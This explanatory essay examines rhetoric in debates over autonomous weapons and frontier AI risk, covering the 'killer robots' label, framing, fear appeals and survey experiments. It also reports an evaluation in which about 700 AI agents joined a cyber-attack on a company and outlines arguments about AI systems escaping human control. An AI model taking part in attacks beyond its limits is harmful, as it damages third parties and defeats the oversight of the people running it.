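# Rhetorical devices in advocacy about autonomous weapons and frontier AI risk

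## The two debates and how persuasion is analysed

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human approval. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments, campaign groups, scientists and companies argue in public about the dangers of both. They disagree on whether states should ban or restrict autonomous weapons by treaty. They also disagree on whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe (mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction) and on what governments and laboratories should do about it. Part of the harm in each case lies in the future, where nobody can inspect it, so advocates on every side use rhetorical devices. These are ways of presenting a claim, chosen to persuade beyond the evidence stated.

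### Autonomous weapons

Experts including roboticists and lawyers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to call for international action. According to Stop Killer Robots, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations set up the wider Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. A month later, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against autonomous weapons. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. Human Rights Watch (2013) argued for acting quickly because investment, technological momentum and new military doctrine would soon make the weapons impossible to stop.

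At the launch, the coalition demanded a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The coalition, which now has more than 300 member organisations according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, has since narrowed its demand. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

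Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group cautioned that no part of the text was agreed until all of it was.

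That description depends on what a weapon does. It excludes a remotely piloted drone if a human operator makes the targeting decisions, and Anews points out that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

Support for new rules is broad, but how broad depends on what is proposed. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*; China abstained. Around 100 countries favoured legally binding rules within a short time, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer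 robots' by 2028* (2026). An advocate who cites the 163 votes as support for a binding treaty therefore overstates the result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the Pope and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) all want binding rules. Some governments that do not want them hold that existing international humanitarian law, which already applies to these weapons, is adequate.

Supporters of the two positions met at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, while the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, and delegates spent most of the rest of the week discussing vocabulary.

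Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the wording changed from draft to draft. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" in square brackets as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". During the last night, the pro-treaty majority gave up "protocol". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of his detail rests on what delegates said in corridors. But the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the main point, that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according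 to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol or a non-binding document.

### AI catastrophe

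The second debate has no treaty and no single forum. Its best-known early text is an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also work on the harms of AI. These researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing.

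Those who warn of catastrophe argue roughly as follows. Developers are building ever more capable systems, at a pace that is hard to predict. Nobody has a method for ensuring that such a system's goals are compatible with human goals, because complex human objectives are very hard to specify in code. If development continues, someone will eventually build autonomous agents that humans cannot control. The critics reject the last step or give it a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. They also complain that those who warn of catastrophe assign it probabilities without evidence and do not describe how it would happen.

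Bristow and colleagues see this disagreement over how likely uncontrollable agents are as arguably one of the underlying causes of the whole quarrel, since it leads to disputes about urgency, money and good faith. The two sides also differ in their values. A person can think a catastrophe is possible and still believe that people already harmed by biased software deserve attention first.

Researchers and institutes were the most visible voices in 2023, and critics complained that their outlook had shaped prominent government responses. By 2026 heads of laboratories had joined them, and there were incidents to argue about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber-security evaluation in July. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive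 of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, while ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The July attack weakens the claim that agents acting outside their limits are pure speculation, but it does not show whether such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe.

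The two debates share people and, increasingly, arguments. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, was also among those who condemned the Geneva outcome. According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the ICRC argued after the conference that states had no time to lose on autonomous weapons because AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. This argument has some force for weapons that run on advanced AI, but much less for those built on simple sensors and fixed rules.

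### Character, emotion and reasoning

The oldest tools for analysing such language come from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion: the character the speaker displays (ethos), the emotion the speech stirs in the audience (pathos) and the reasoning it sets out (logos).

Jody Williams spoke for the campaign at its launch. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* introduces her as a Nobel Peace Laureate before giving her view that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield crosses a fundamental moral line. The prize lends weight to her moral judgement, which she does not otherwise support in that sentence. States also appeal to character. On the day Russia blocked the agenda in Geneva, its representative promised the conference Moscow's "full,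 positive and constructive support".

Guterres appealed to emotion in his video message to the same meeting when he spoke of "these merciless weapons". Taken literally, "merciless" applies equally to rifles and shells. The word has its effect because listeners imagine a soldier in the machine's place who might have chosen not to fire.

The appeal to reasoning in this debate starts from the law, which requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A person who does not know which target a weapon will strike, or when and where, will struggle to make those judgements. The ICRC therefore argues that autonomous weapons make the law harder to obey. A government that opposes a treaty can accept every step of this argument and reply that the remedy is to enforce existing law. That reply addresses the reasoning,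 and neither Williams's prize nor Guterres's adjective makes it stronger or weaker.

### Frame, analogy, metaphor and stereotype

Four further terms are easy to confuse. A *frame* is a selection of some features of an issue that suggests what the problem is and what should be done. The Geneva agreement, for example, was framed in two ways. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) said that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". Thöni called the result a great achievement for disarmament, and evidence that diplomacy still works in a divided world. Both descriptions have some basis, since states made no binding commitment but did agree, after more than a decade of talks, to draw up an instrument. But readers who accept the first will look for another forum, while those who accept the second will wait for 2028. ABC Color also wrote that the 128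 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, which is a mistake rather than a frame because Russia had refused the word "negotiate".

An *analogy* is an argument that two things that share some relations also share another. Bristow and colleagues report a worry, among people who fear uncontrollable AI, that dealing only with today's algorithmic harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. In this analogy, biased software is to runaway AI as the chairs were to the sinking ship. Rearranging the chairs could not save any passengers, so work on bias alone cannot save humanity. Because the comparison is explicit, a critic can test it. It assumes that the ship is sinking, which is the point in dispute. It also treats algorithmic harms as trivial, although an applicant who loses a job to a biased program has suffered a real harm.

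In a *metaphor*, a speaker describes one thing as if it were another, usually without stating the comparison. Cordula Droege of the ICRC said that without regulation it would be much harder to "put the genie back in the bottle", a remark reprinted in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Her point depends only on release being hard to reverse. But a genie also has a will of its own and escapes all at once, and listeners may attribute those features to AI weapons without noticing, because nobody has asserted them.

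A *stereotype* is a fixed picture of a group that people use in place of evidence about its members. Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotypes from the AI debate, which they label "Ethics" and "Alignment", to challenge them. In the caricature, Ethics people care only about present social harms and dismiss technical progress as hype, while Alignment people care only about extinction and see every problem as technical. Many researchers fit neither picture, and the two communities support many of the same policy proposals. The stereotypes are still useful to a speaker because they let an audience dismiss a claim once it has assigned the person making it to a group.

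### What a survey experiment can show

Close reading can identify a device but can't show whether it worked on anyone, so researchers test this with survey experiments. They write two or more versions of a text that differ in one respect, randomly assign each respondent one version to read, and ask everyone the same questions. To study Guterres's adjective, they might show half of a sample an appeal to restrict "these weapons" and the other half an appeal to restrict "these merciless weapons", then ask everyone whether they support a treaty. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, knowledge of weapons and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If their answers differ by more than chance would ordinarily produce, the adjective is the likely cause.

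Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read each version, and that 60% of the "merciless" group support a treaty against 54% of the other. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how far the luck of the draw typically throws such an estimate off, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 2 to 10 points. The adjective probably did something, and it may not have done much. With only 100 people in each group the standard error would be 7 points, and the same gap could easily be an accident.

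An ordinary poll does not include such a comparison. Ipsos found in December 2018 that 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but that result alone cannot show how much a different wording would have changed the figure. Comparing people who have read campaign material with people who have not does not reliably show the material's effect either, because those who seek it out may already have agreed with it.

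Survey experiments have weaknesses of their own. Respondents often read one short text, hear no reply from the other side and answer within minutes, whereas real campaigns last for years and meet opposition. If a word wins over some readers and repels as many others, the average will show no effect. It is also difficult to change only one feature of a text. If researchers add a sentence about civilian deaths, they add both emotion and information, and they cannot tell from the result which had the effect.

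Even a clean result shows only that a text persuaded people. To learn whether it informed them, researchers have to ask factual questions, such as whether a remotely piloted drone counts as an autonomous weapon. A text might raise support for a treaty by 6 points while leading more readers to believe that every military drone picks its own targets, or it might teach readers to tell remotely piloted drones from autonomous ones without changing their minds about the treaty. Respondents' answers also cannot settle whether a text is true. The truth of claims about autonomous weapons depends on evidence about how the weapons behave and how armies use them, and public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a given attack. Claims about frontier AI have to be judged by tests of the systems and by how sound the predictions drawn from those tests are.

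Pointing out a rhetorical device does not refute the argument that uses it. Droege's genie metaphor expresses the claim that states will find autonomous weapons harder to restrict once they are in wide use. A critic has to answer that claim, perhaps by noting that the CCW has a protocol on mines, which armies had used for decades before 1980. The same holds on the other side of the AI debate, where some critics of catastrophe warnings have dismissed large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "spicy autocorrect". The jibe implies that these models could not become the basis of autonomous agents, and answering that claim requires examining what the models can do.

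## The name "killer robots" and images from science fiction

Newspapers write about "killer robots", while states negotiate over "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The two phrases cover roughly the same weapons, but a reader new to the subject may form quite different ideas of it depending on which phrase they read first.

People tend to understand a category through a prototype, the example that comes to mind first. The word "bird" is more likely to bring to mind a sparrow than a penguin. For an armed robot, the prototype is probably a metal soldier on two legs, and for many people it will be the machine from the *Terminator* films. The real category is much wider. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) lists drones, unmanned ground and sea vehicles and even computer viruses among the things the technical term can refer to. A reader who pictures a walking soldier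 may conclude that no autonomous weapon exists yet, and may not recognise one that looks like an ordinary small aircraft.

The word "killer" also suggests intent. English speakers mostly use it for people, and they don't usually call a landmine a killer mine. It is only a suggestion, since they also speak of killer bees and killer whales. Still, the name presents the machine as the culprit, which is in tension with the campaign's own legal case. In Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for members last updated in 2020, two authors from Harvard Law School argue that a robot could not be criminally responsible because it lacks a mental state such as intent, and that the people around it would usually escape liability too.

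The phrase "killer robots" suits the press because it takes up only 13 characters in a headline, while "lethal autonomous weapons systems" takes up 33. In 2026, newspapers in Singapore and Los Angeles used it in headlines about the Geneva talks, although no state was negotiating about anything under that name.

### Why campaigners took the name

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed leading advocates in depth and took part in the campaign's events as an observer for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). In an earlier essay, Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), she reported how campaigners explained the name to her.

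On her account, journalists were already using *Terminator* and the television series *Battlestar Galactica* to report on military robots in 2007, before the campaign began. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked disarmament organisations for help, they refused because they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. By the time they launched a campaign in 2013, they had decided that they could not avoid the association, and they adopted the name "killer robots" to deal with it. Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, compared this to wearing an insult as armour. He advised mentioning the science fiction at the start, then moving on to the real world.

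*To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots* (Acheson, 2018) opens with a dystopian nightmare of machines making life-and-death decisions. It then sets aside Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in *Terminator*, and the Cylons, the robot enemies in *Battlestar Galactica*, and turns to more than 380 partly autonomous weapon systems in use or development in at least 12 countries. But Acheson qualifies the dismissal with "at least, not yet", so the fiction still serves as a forecast.

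Campaigners also changed their vocabulary to suit their audience. They told Carpenter that they wrote "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. They spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" to governments and military lawyers, and discussed the legal principles of proportionality and distinction with them. The handbook treats all these names as interchangeable and gives members a positive way to state the goal, as retaining "meaningful human control" over weapons and the use of force.

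The phrase "meaningful human control" is a shrewd choice, since few governments would argue for meaningless control. But states can agree on it without settling what kind of control they mean. In a chapter of the handbook's earlier edition (Hunt 2019, *Campaigner's Kit*), the roboticist Noel Sharkey lists wordings that states prefer, from "appropriate levels of human control" to "person in the loop". He writes that all of them describe some form of control, and that the important question is what kind would allow a proper judgement about a target.

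The campaign mostly avoided images of menacing humanoids. Its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and its logo combined gears with crosshairs. Carpenter reports that campaigners made these choices to separate the issue from Hollywood. Mary Wareham, the coordinator, said that the campaign loved robots and objected only to arming them. She also said that it had stated in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator.

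The campaign did not always hold back from science fiction references. Carpenter's 2016 article lists two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter defends writers linked to the campaign on the grounds that news editors usually choose the headlines, but the Robocop piece appeared on the campaign's own website.

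Others used the films more freely. When governments held their first expert meeting in Geneva in May 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* announced "Judgment Day" for killer robots and printed a still from *Robocop*. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned either film from the floor at the meeting, but speakers who favoured the weapons did, to present the campaign's case as hype. Another expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* before promising an objective view. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributes most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers. She is sympathetic to the campaign, and her account of its motives depends largely on what campaigners told her after the name had caught on.

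### What the diplomatic term leaves out

"Lethal autonomous weapons systems" sounds neutral by comparison, but it hides things too. A US Department of Defense definition quoted by Bächle and Bareis describes weapons that "once activated" can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it, and the target may be a person. The phrase "killer robots" has its faults, but it makes clear that these weapons can kill people, which the definition does not.

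The word "lethal" also doesn't accurately describe everything the term covers. A weapon that attacks only radar stations may kill nobody, and a police robot with a Taser is not meant to kill, but either could fit the Geneva expert group's working description.

The word "autonomous" causes more confusion. In everyday use, an autonomous person governs their own life, whereas engineers apply the word to any device that runs without an operator. Bächle and Bareis note that it remains vague in what sense, and to what degree, these weapons are autonomous, and argue that people fill the gap with whatever ideas they already have, including those from science fiction. If they are right, diplomats who say "autonomous weapons" instead of "killer robots" do not stop listeners from picturing the Terminator. They may even make it more likely, because the drier term gives listeners so little else to imagine.

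Neither name refers to the people who design, buy and switch on such a weapon, or covers software that recommends targets to a human who then decides. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives the example of Palantir, which claimed that its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine. Such software is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but it may matter just as much to someone who worries about how far machines influence who dies in war.

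### Testing the label

Critics of the campaign assumed that its name frightened people, and the columnist Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of scare tactics. Carpenter tested the assumption in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens and published the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. One question asked how respondents felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a version in dry military language about weapons, and half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked whether they supported a ban campaign. Half saw the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and half saw a description of a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons.

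Whichever description they read, most respondents opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported the idea of a campaign to ban them. The small differences between the groups were within the margin of error.

If about 55% of each group of 500 opposed the weapons, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 6 percentage points either side of the estimated difference. Carpenter's result makes a large effect unlikely, but the study could easily have missed an effect of three or four points.

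The difference in wording that Carpenter tested was also smaller than the dispute over the name would suggest. "Killer" appeared only in the question about the campaign. The question about the weapons used "lethal robots" for one group and "robotic weapons" for the other, so both groups had robots in mind. Respondents also read that the machines would choose human targets, which may have alarmed them regardless of the label. Carpenter did not test how the name affects newspaper readers who see only a headline, without that description.

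The legal chapter of the campaign's handbook cites the 2018 Ipsos poll as showing majority opposition to "killer robots", but Ipsos had reported opposition to "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Given her result, the figure would probably have been similar under either name, but an honest report of the poll would have used Ipsos's term.

Information about how an army would use the weapons does seem to change people's views. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gave respondents different contexts and found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that he had taken all his scenarios except the baseline from the case in favour. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had primed people with machines that slaughtered civilians. Horowitz replied in Duck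 of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that they agreed his experiment showed that attitudes vary with the context people receive. Carpenter's objection is a good reason not to treat the answers to any one of his scenarios as the public's settled view, but it doesn't refute the effect of context.

### Testing the films

The *Terminator* films might have frightened people long before they heard the term "killer robots". The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had not made the films.

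Kevin Young and Carpenter examined this in a 2018 journal article, which they summarised for the website Good Authority. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, an effect psychologists call priming. The other half answered it afterwards. Across the whole sample, priming made no significant difference. The label made no significant difference either, even after Young and Carpenter allowed for other influences on people's attitudes.

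That second finding probably comes from the same survey answers as the first, in which case it is not a replication. Carpenter had already described a May 2013 survey with the same film questions and the same split.

Young and Carpenter did find that the people most familiar with science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. Less familiar viewers did not show this pattern. The fans' greater opposition is only a correlation, since nobody assigned people to watch films, and heavy viewers may differ from others in age, politics or how much they have thought about robots. The priming effect is better evidence, because the order of the questions was random. But it concerns a small part of a sample of 1,000, and results for small subgroups often fail to replicate.

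Survey respondents could also explain their views. Most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the importance of human judgement, accountability for mistakes or the danger of a tyrant using the weapons. Few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter take this as a sign that people fear the weapons themselves. The responses give that view some support, though people do not always know where their fears came from.

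A picture of a red-eyed metal skull is a stronger stimulus than a list of titles. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures, though in relation to AI in general rather than weapons. In March 2020, 1,936 US adults read a short definition of AI. One group read nothing more. Another also read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and a fourth read both statements.

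The researchers crossed these four texts with four image conditions:

- no image
- an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two personal robots, humanlike but not unsettlingly so
- menacing film AIs: the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron from the Marvel films

This made 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and the researchers averaged each person's answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

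The images had no significant effect by themselves, but the texts had a small one. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read only the alarming one, and neither figure differed significantly from the 2.50 of the group with no added text. The combination of text and images also had a small effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful statement came with Siri and the speaker, and lowest, at 2.22, when the alarming statement came with Skynet and Ultron. This gap of almost half a point is between the highest and lowest of 16 averages, which would have differed somewhat by chance alone. The researchers estimated that the combination explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

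Bingaman and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have known what to conclude from a picture without a text to guide them. If so, a picture of the Terminator will change few minds when it appears next to a neutral report, but may slightly strengthen a warning. The experiment measured opinion immediately after a single viewing, so it provides little evidence about the effect of seeing such pictures for decades.

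### Fiction and opinion outside the United States

All of these experiments used American respondents. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. They described four kinds of story about AI in war and asked which ones people knew and which had influenced them most. In every country, the most common answer to both questions was a story of smarter weapons that can attack and also protect the humans who made them. The story in which a malevolent machine overthrows its creators came second for influence everywhere except Japan, where 34% said none of the stories had influenced them.

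The robot uprising is only one of the fictions that people bring to the subject. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, pointed to the variety of armed robots in American film and television and asked why the uprising in particular had become so prominent in politics. Even the Terminator, as Bode and colleagues note, protects its human companions in the second film, carries out their commands and uses force with superhuman precision. Supporters of autonomous weapons promise something close to this.

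In a chapter of the book that Bächle and Bareis edited, Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan look more closely at the 510 Indian respondents. Of these, 57% said popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether to regulate such technology. When asked how, half said they did not know, and another 15% gave unusable replies, including pasted text. Bode and Mohan draw no firm conclusion about fiction's influence on views of regulation, and quoting the 57% without these details is misleading.

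Survey responses from India also weaken the case that frightening films produce opposition to autonomous weapons. Respondents there named Indian films such as *Enthiran*, in which a robot meant for the army turns murderous after a rival scientist tampers with it. But in the Ipsos polls of 2018 and 2020, India was the only country polled where a majority supported autonomous weapons, with 56% in favour in the later poll. Bode and Mohan suggest that India's conflicts with its neighbours may help explain why some respondents saw such weapons as useful.

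One item in the questionnaire showed people five pictures, including a humanoid killer robot and an autonomous drone, and asked how well each matched their understanding of weaponised AI. This comes close to testing the idea of a prototype, but both publications concentrate on other questions. The answers would show what people picture, though only a split-wording test could show whether the label caused them to picture it.

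### Whether the name trivialises the issue

Some people who take the danger seriously have the opposite complaint, that the name makes it sound silly. A commenter on Carpenter's post at Duck of Minerva asked why anyone would use comic-book language for such a serious issue when opponents could use it to belittle the campaign. Carpenter replied that she had tested both possibilities and found little effect in either direction. If the name made the cause look ridiculous to the public, fewer people should have backed the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" than a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. Her survey found no such difference, within its precision.

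But her respondents were ordinary citizens, and the complaint is stronger when applied to officials and specialists. The disarmament organisations that first refused to take up the issue did so partly because they feared ridicule. Melzer could begin his talk with a Terminator because he expected a room of diplomats to get the point. Campaigners dropped the name when they spoke to governments, which suggests they thought it would weaken their case. A fair test would give officials or officers the same policy paper under two titles and ask how seriously they took it.

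It is also uncertain what the campaign gained from the name. In 2013 Carpenter wrote that the name seemed to affect media coverage, and that practitioners had always meant it more for journalists than for the public. A year later, in Good Authority, she called it a myth that the issue had received media attention because of the name, since reporters had been referring to *Terminator* for years. Both statements could be true if the name helped an already attractive story spread. Neither piece includes a count of articles before and after the campaign's launch, which would be an obvious first check.

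### "Superintelligence" and "rogue AI"

Advocates in the debate about AI catastrophe have no single label as catchy as "killer robots". "Superintelligence" names a level of ability and implies that intelligence lies on one scale, with the machine above humans. A critic who thinks that abilities come in many separate kinds will object to the word before considering any argument about danger. The word does not imply a motive or suggest a particular physical form. The best-known film example is probably HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has no body.

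"Rogue AI" works more like "killer robots". A rogue is a person or animal that has broken away from the rules of its group, so the phrase suggests both a will and an earlier obedience. "Loss of control", which can describe the same event, directs attention to the people who were supposed to be in charge. The choice matters because the argument for catastrophe requires only a capable machine whose goals are incompatible with human goals, not a hostile one. The survey by Bode and colleagues shows how easily capability and hostility are confused, because its description of the uprising story combines super-intelligence with malevolence in a single phrase.

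The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues is only indirectly relevant to these names, because it varied what people read about the consequences of AI and called the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout. To test the names, researchers could give two groups the same account of a system that escapes its operators, using the term "rogue AI" for one group and "loss of control" for the other. Besides support for regulation, they should measure what people believe about the system, such as whether it wanted to escape. Carpenter's survey suggests that a label can leave support for a ban almost unchanged, but she did not ask whether people who read "killer robots" believed that the machines have intentions or walk on two legs.

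## Appeals to fear and to human dignity

A *fear appeal* is a description of a threat meant to persuade people to take action that would avert it. Health campaigners have long used fear appeals to promote sunscreen, condoms and vaccines, and much of the experimental evidence comes from their field. Advocates concerned with autonomous weapons and AI catastrophe do the same when they describe a horror and then ask for a treaty, a pause or a signature. Carpenter's surveys suggest that the label "killer robots" has little effect on opinion by itself, but a fear appeal is longer than a label and can explain why people are in danger and what they can do about it.

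### From threat to action or denial

Communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories could explain why some frightening messages work, but not why others fail or backfire. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) set out the process in steps.

According to Witte, people who receive such a message first judge how much harm the threat would do (its *severity*) and how likely it is to happen to them (their *susceptibility*). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they give it no further attention. Her example is radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon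 than average.

People who do feel threatened then appraise *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy). If they are confident enough on both counts, they try to control the danger. Someone who learns she is at risk of skin cancer, and believes sunscreen prevents it, puts some on. If the threat seems greater than anything she could do about it, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the risk or get angry at what she sees as manipulation.

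In this model, perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act or defend themselves. Witte's "critical point" is the level at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People with moderate confidence in the remedy become more willing to act as a message gets more frightening, until the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. The critical point is hard to predict because threat and efficacy have no common unit, and Witte says only that people compare them subjectively. A researcher could therefore explain almost any failed message afterwards by saying that it had passed the critical point.

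After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In an opinion poll near two French nuclear power stations, an average of 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect them if one happened. Witte concludes that officials had talked about the threat when people wanted to hear about efficacy, meaning how they could be protected from it.

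She lists reactor accidents, DNA technology and nuclear fallout among the hazards that people dread and know little about, and she expects such hazards to produce high perceived threat and low perceived efficacy. Autonomous weapons and AI catastrophe seem to belong in the same group. But one of her examples doesn't transfer well to politics. She suggests that people who live next to a reactor may respond with "angry protests", which she classes as a way of controlling fear, but a campaign group would count those protests as a success. A political version of the model would also have to include people's confidence that others will act, because getting a treaty, unlike wearing sunscreen, depends on other people.

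### How well frightening messages work

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with 248 independent samples and 27,372 participants. They compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a fear appeal with those of people who received a milder message or none. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, meaning that the fear-appeal group scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, on average, in the direction the message recommended. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had received the fear appeal would score higher about 58% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores, compared with 50% if the fear appeal had no effect.

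Fear appeals had larger effects when the message included a statement about efficacy and when it presented the threat as severe and likely to affect the audience. Effects were also larger when the message recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, instead of repeatedly, and when the audience included more women. Signing a petition is a one-time act, so fear appeals should persuade people to do that more easily than to lobby for years.

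These results support only part of Witte's account. Fear appeals without efficacy statements had weaker effects, as she would expect, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no support for the idea that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones. An advocate who leaves out the remedy probably makes the message less persuasive, but there is little evidence that the average listener will turn against the cause.

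It is less clear what a fear appeal should say about the remedy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Messages had stronger effects when they included information that the recommended action works, but information that the audience can carry it out made no detectable difference. If this applies to politics, a campaigner should spend more time on evidence that a treaty would restrain armies than on how easy it is to sign an online letter.

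These averages call for caution. Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 studies measured fear, so the meta-analysis shows that messages with frightening content persuade, but not whether fear is the reason. Effects on what people do are also less certain than effects on what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, includes only one study that measured behaviour, in which a fear appeal did not change how many people took a tetanus vaccine. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which some researchers hold that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. The findings may also not apply to campaigns for a treaty, because a treaty may take decades, while a person can check a mole or get a vaccine within a week.

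### Two appeals under the model

According to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded a legally binding ban in its early message, and its key argument was that machines will not be able to distinguish civilians from combatants. Human Rights Watch added in 2013 that the weapons would soon become impossible to stop.

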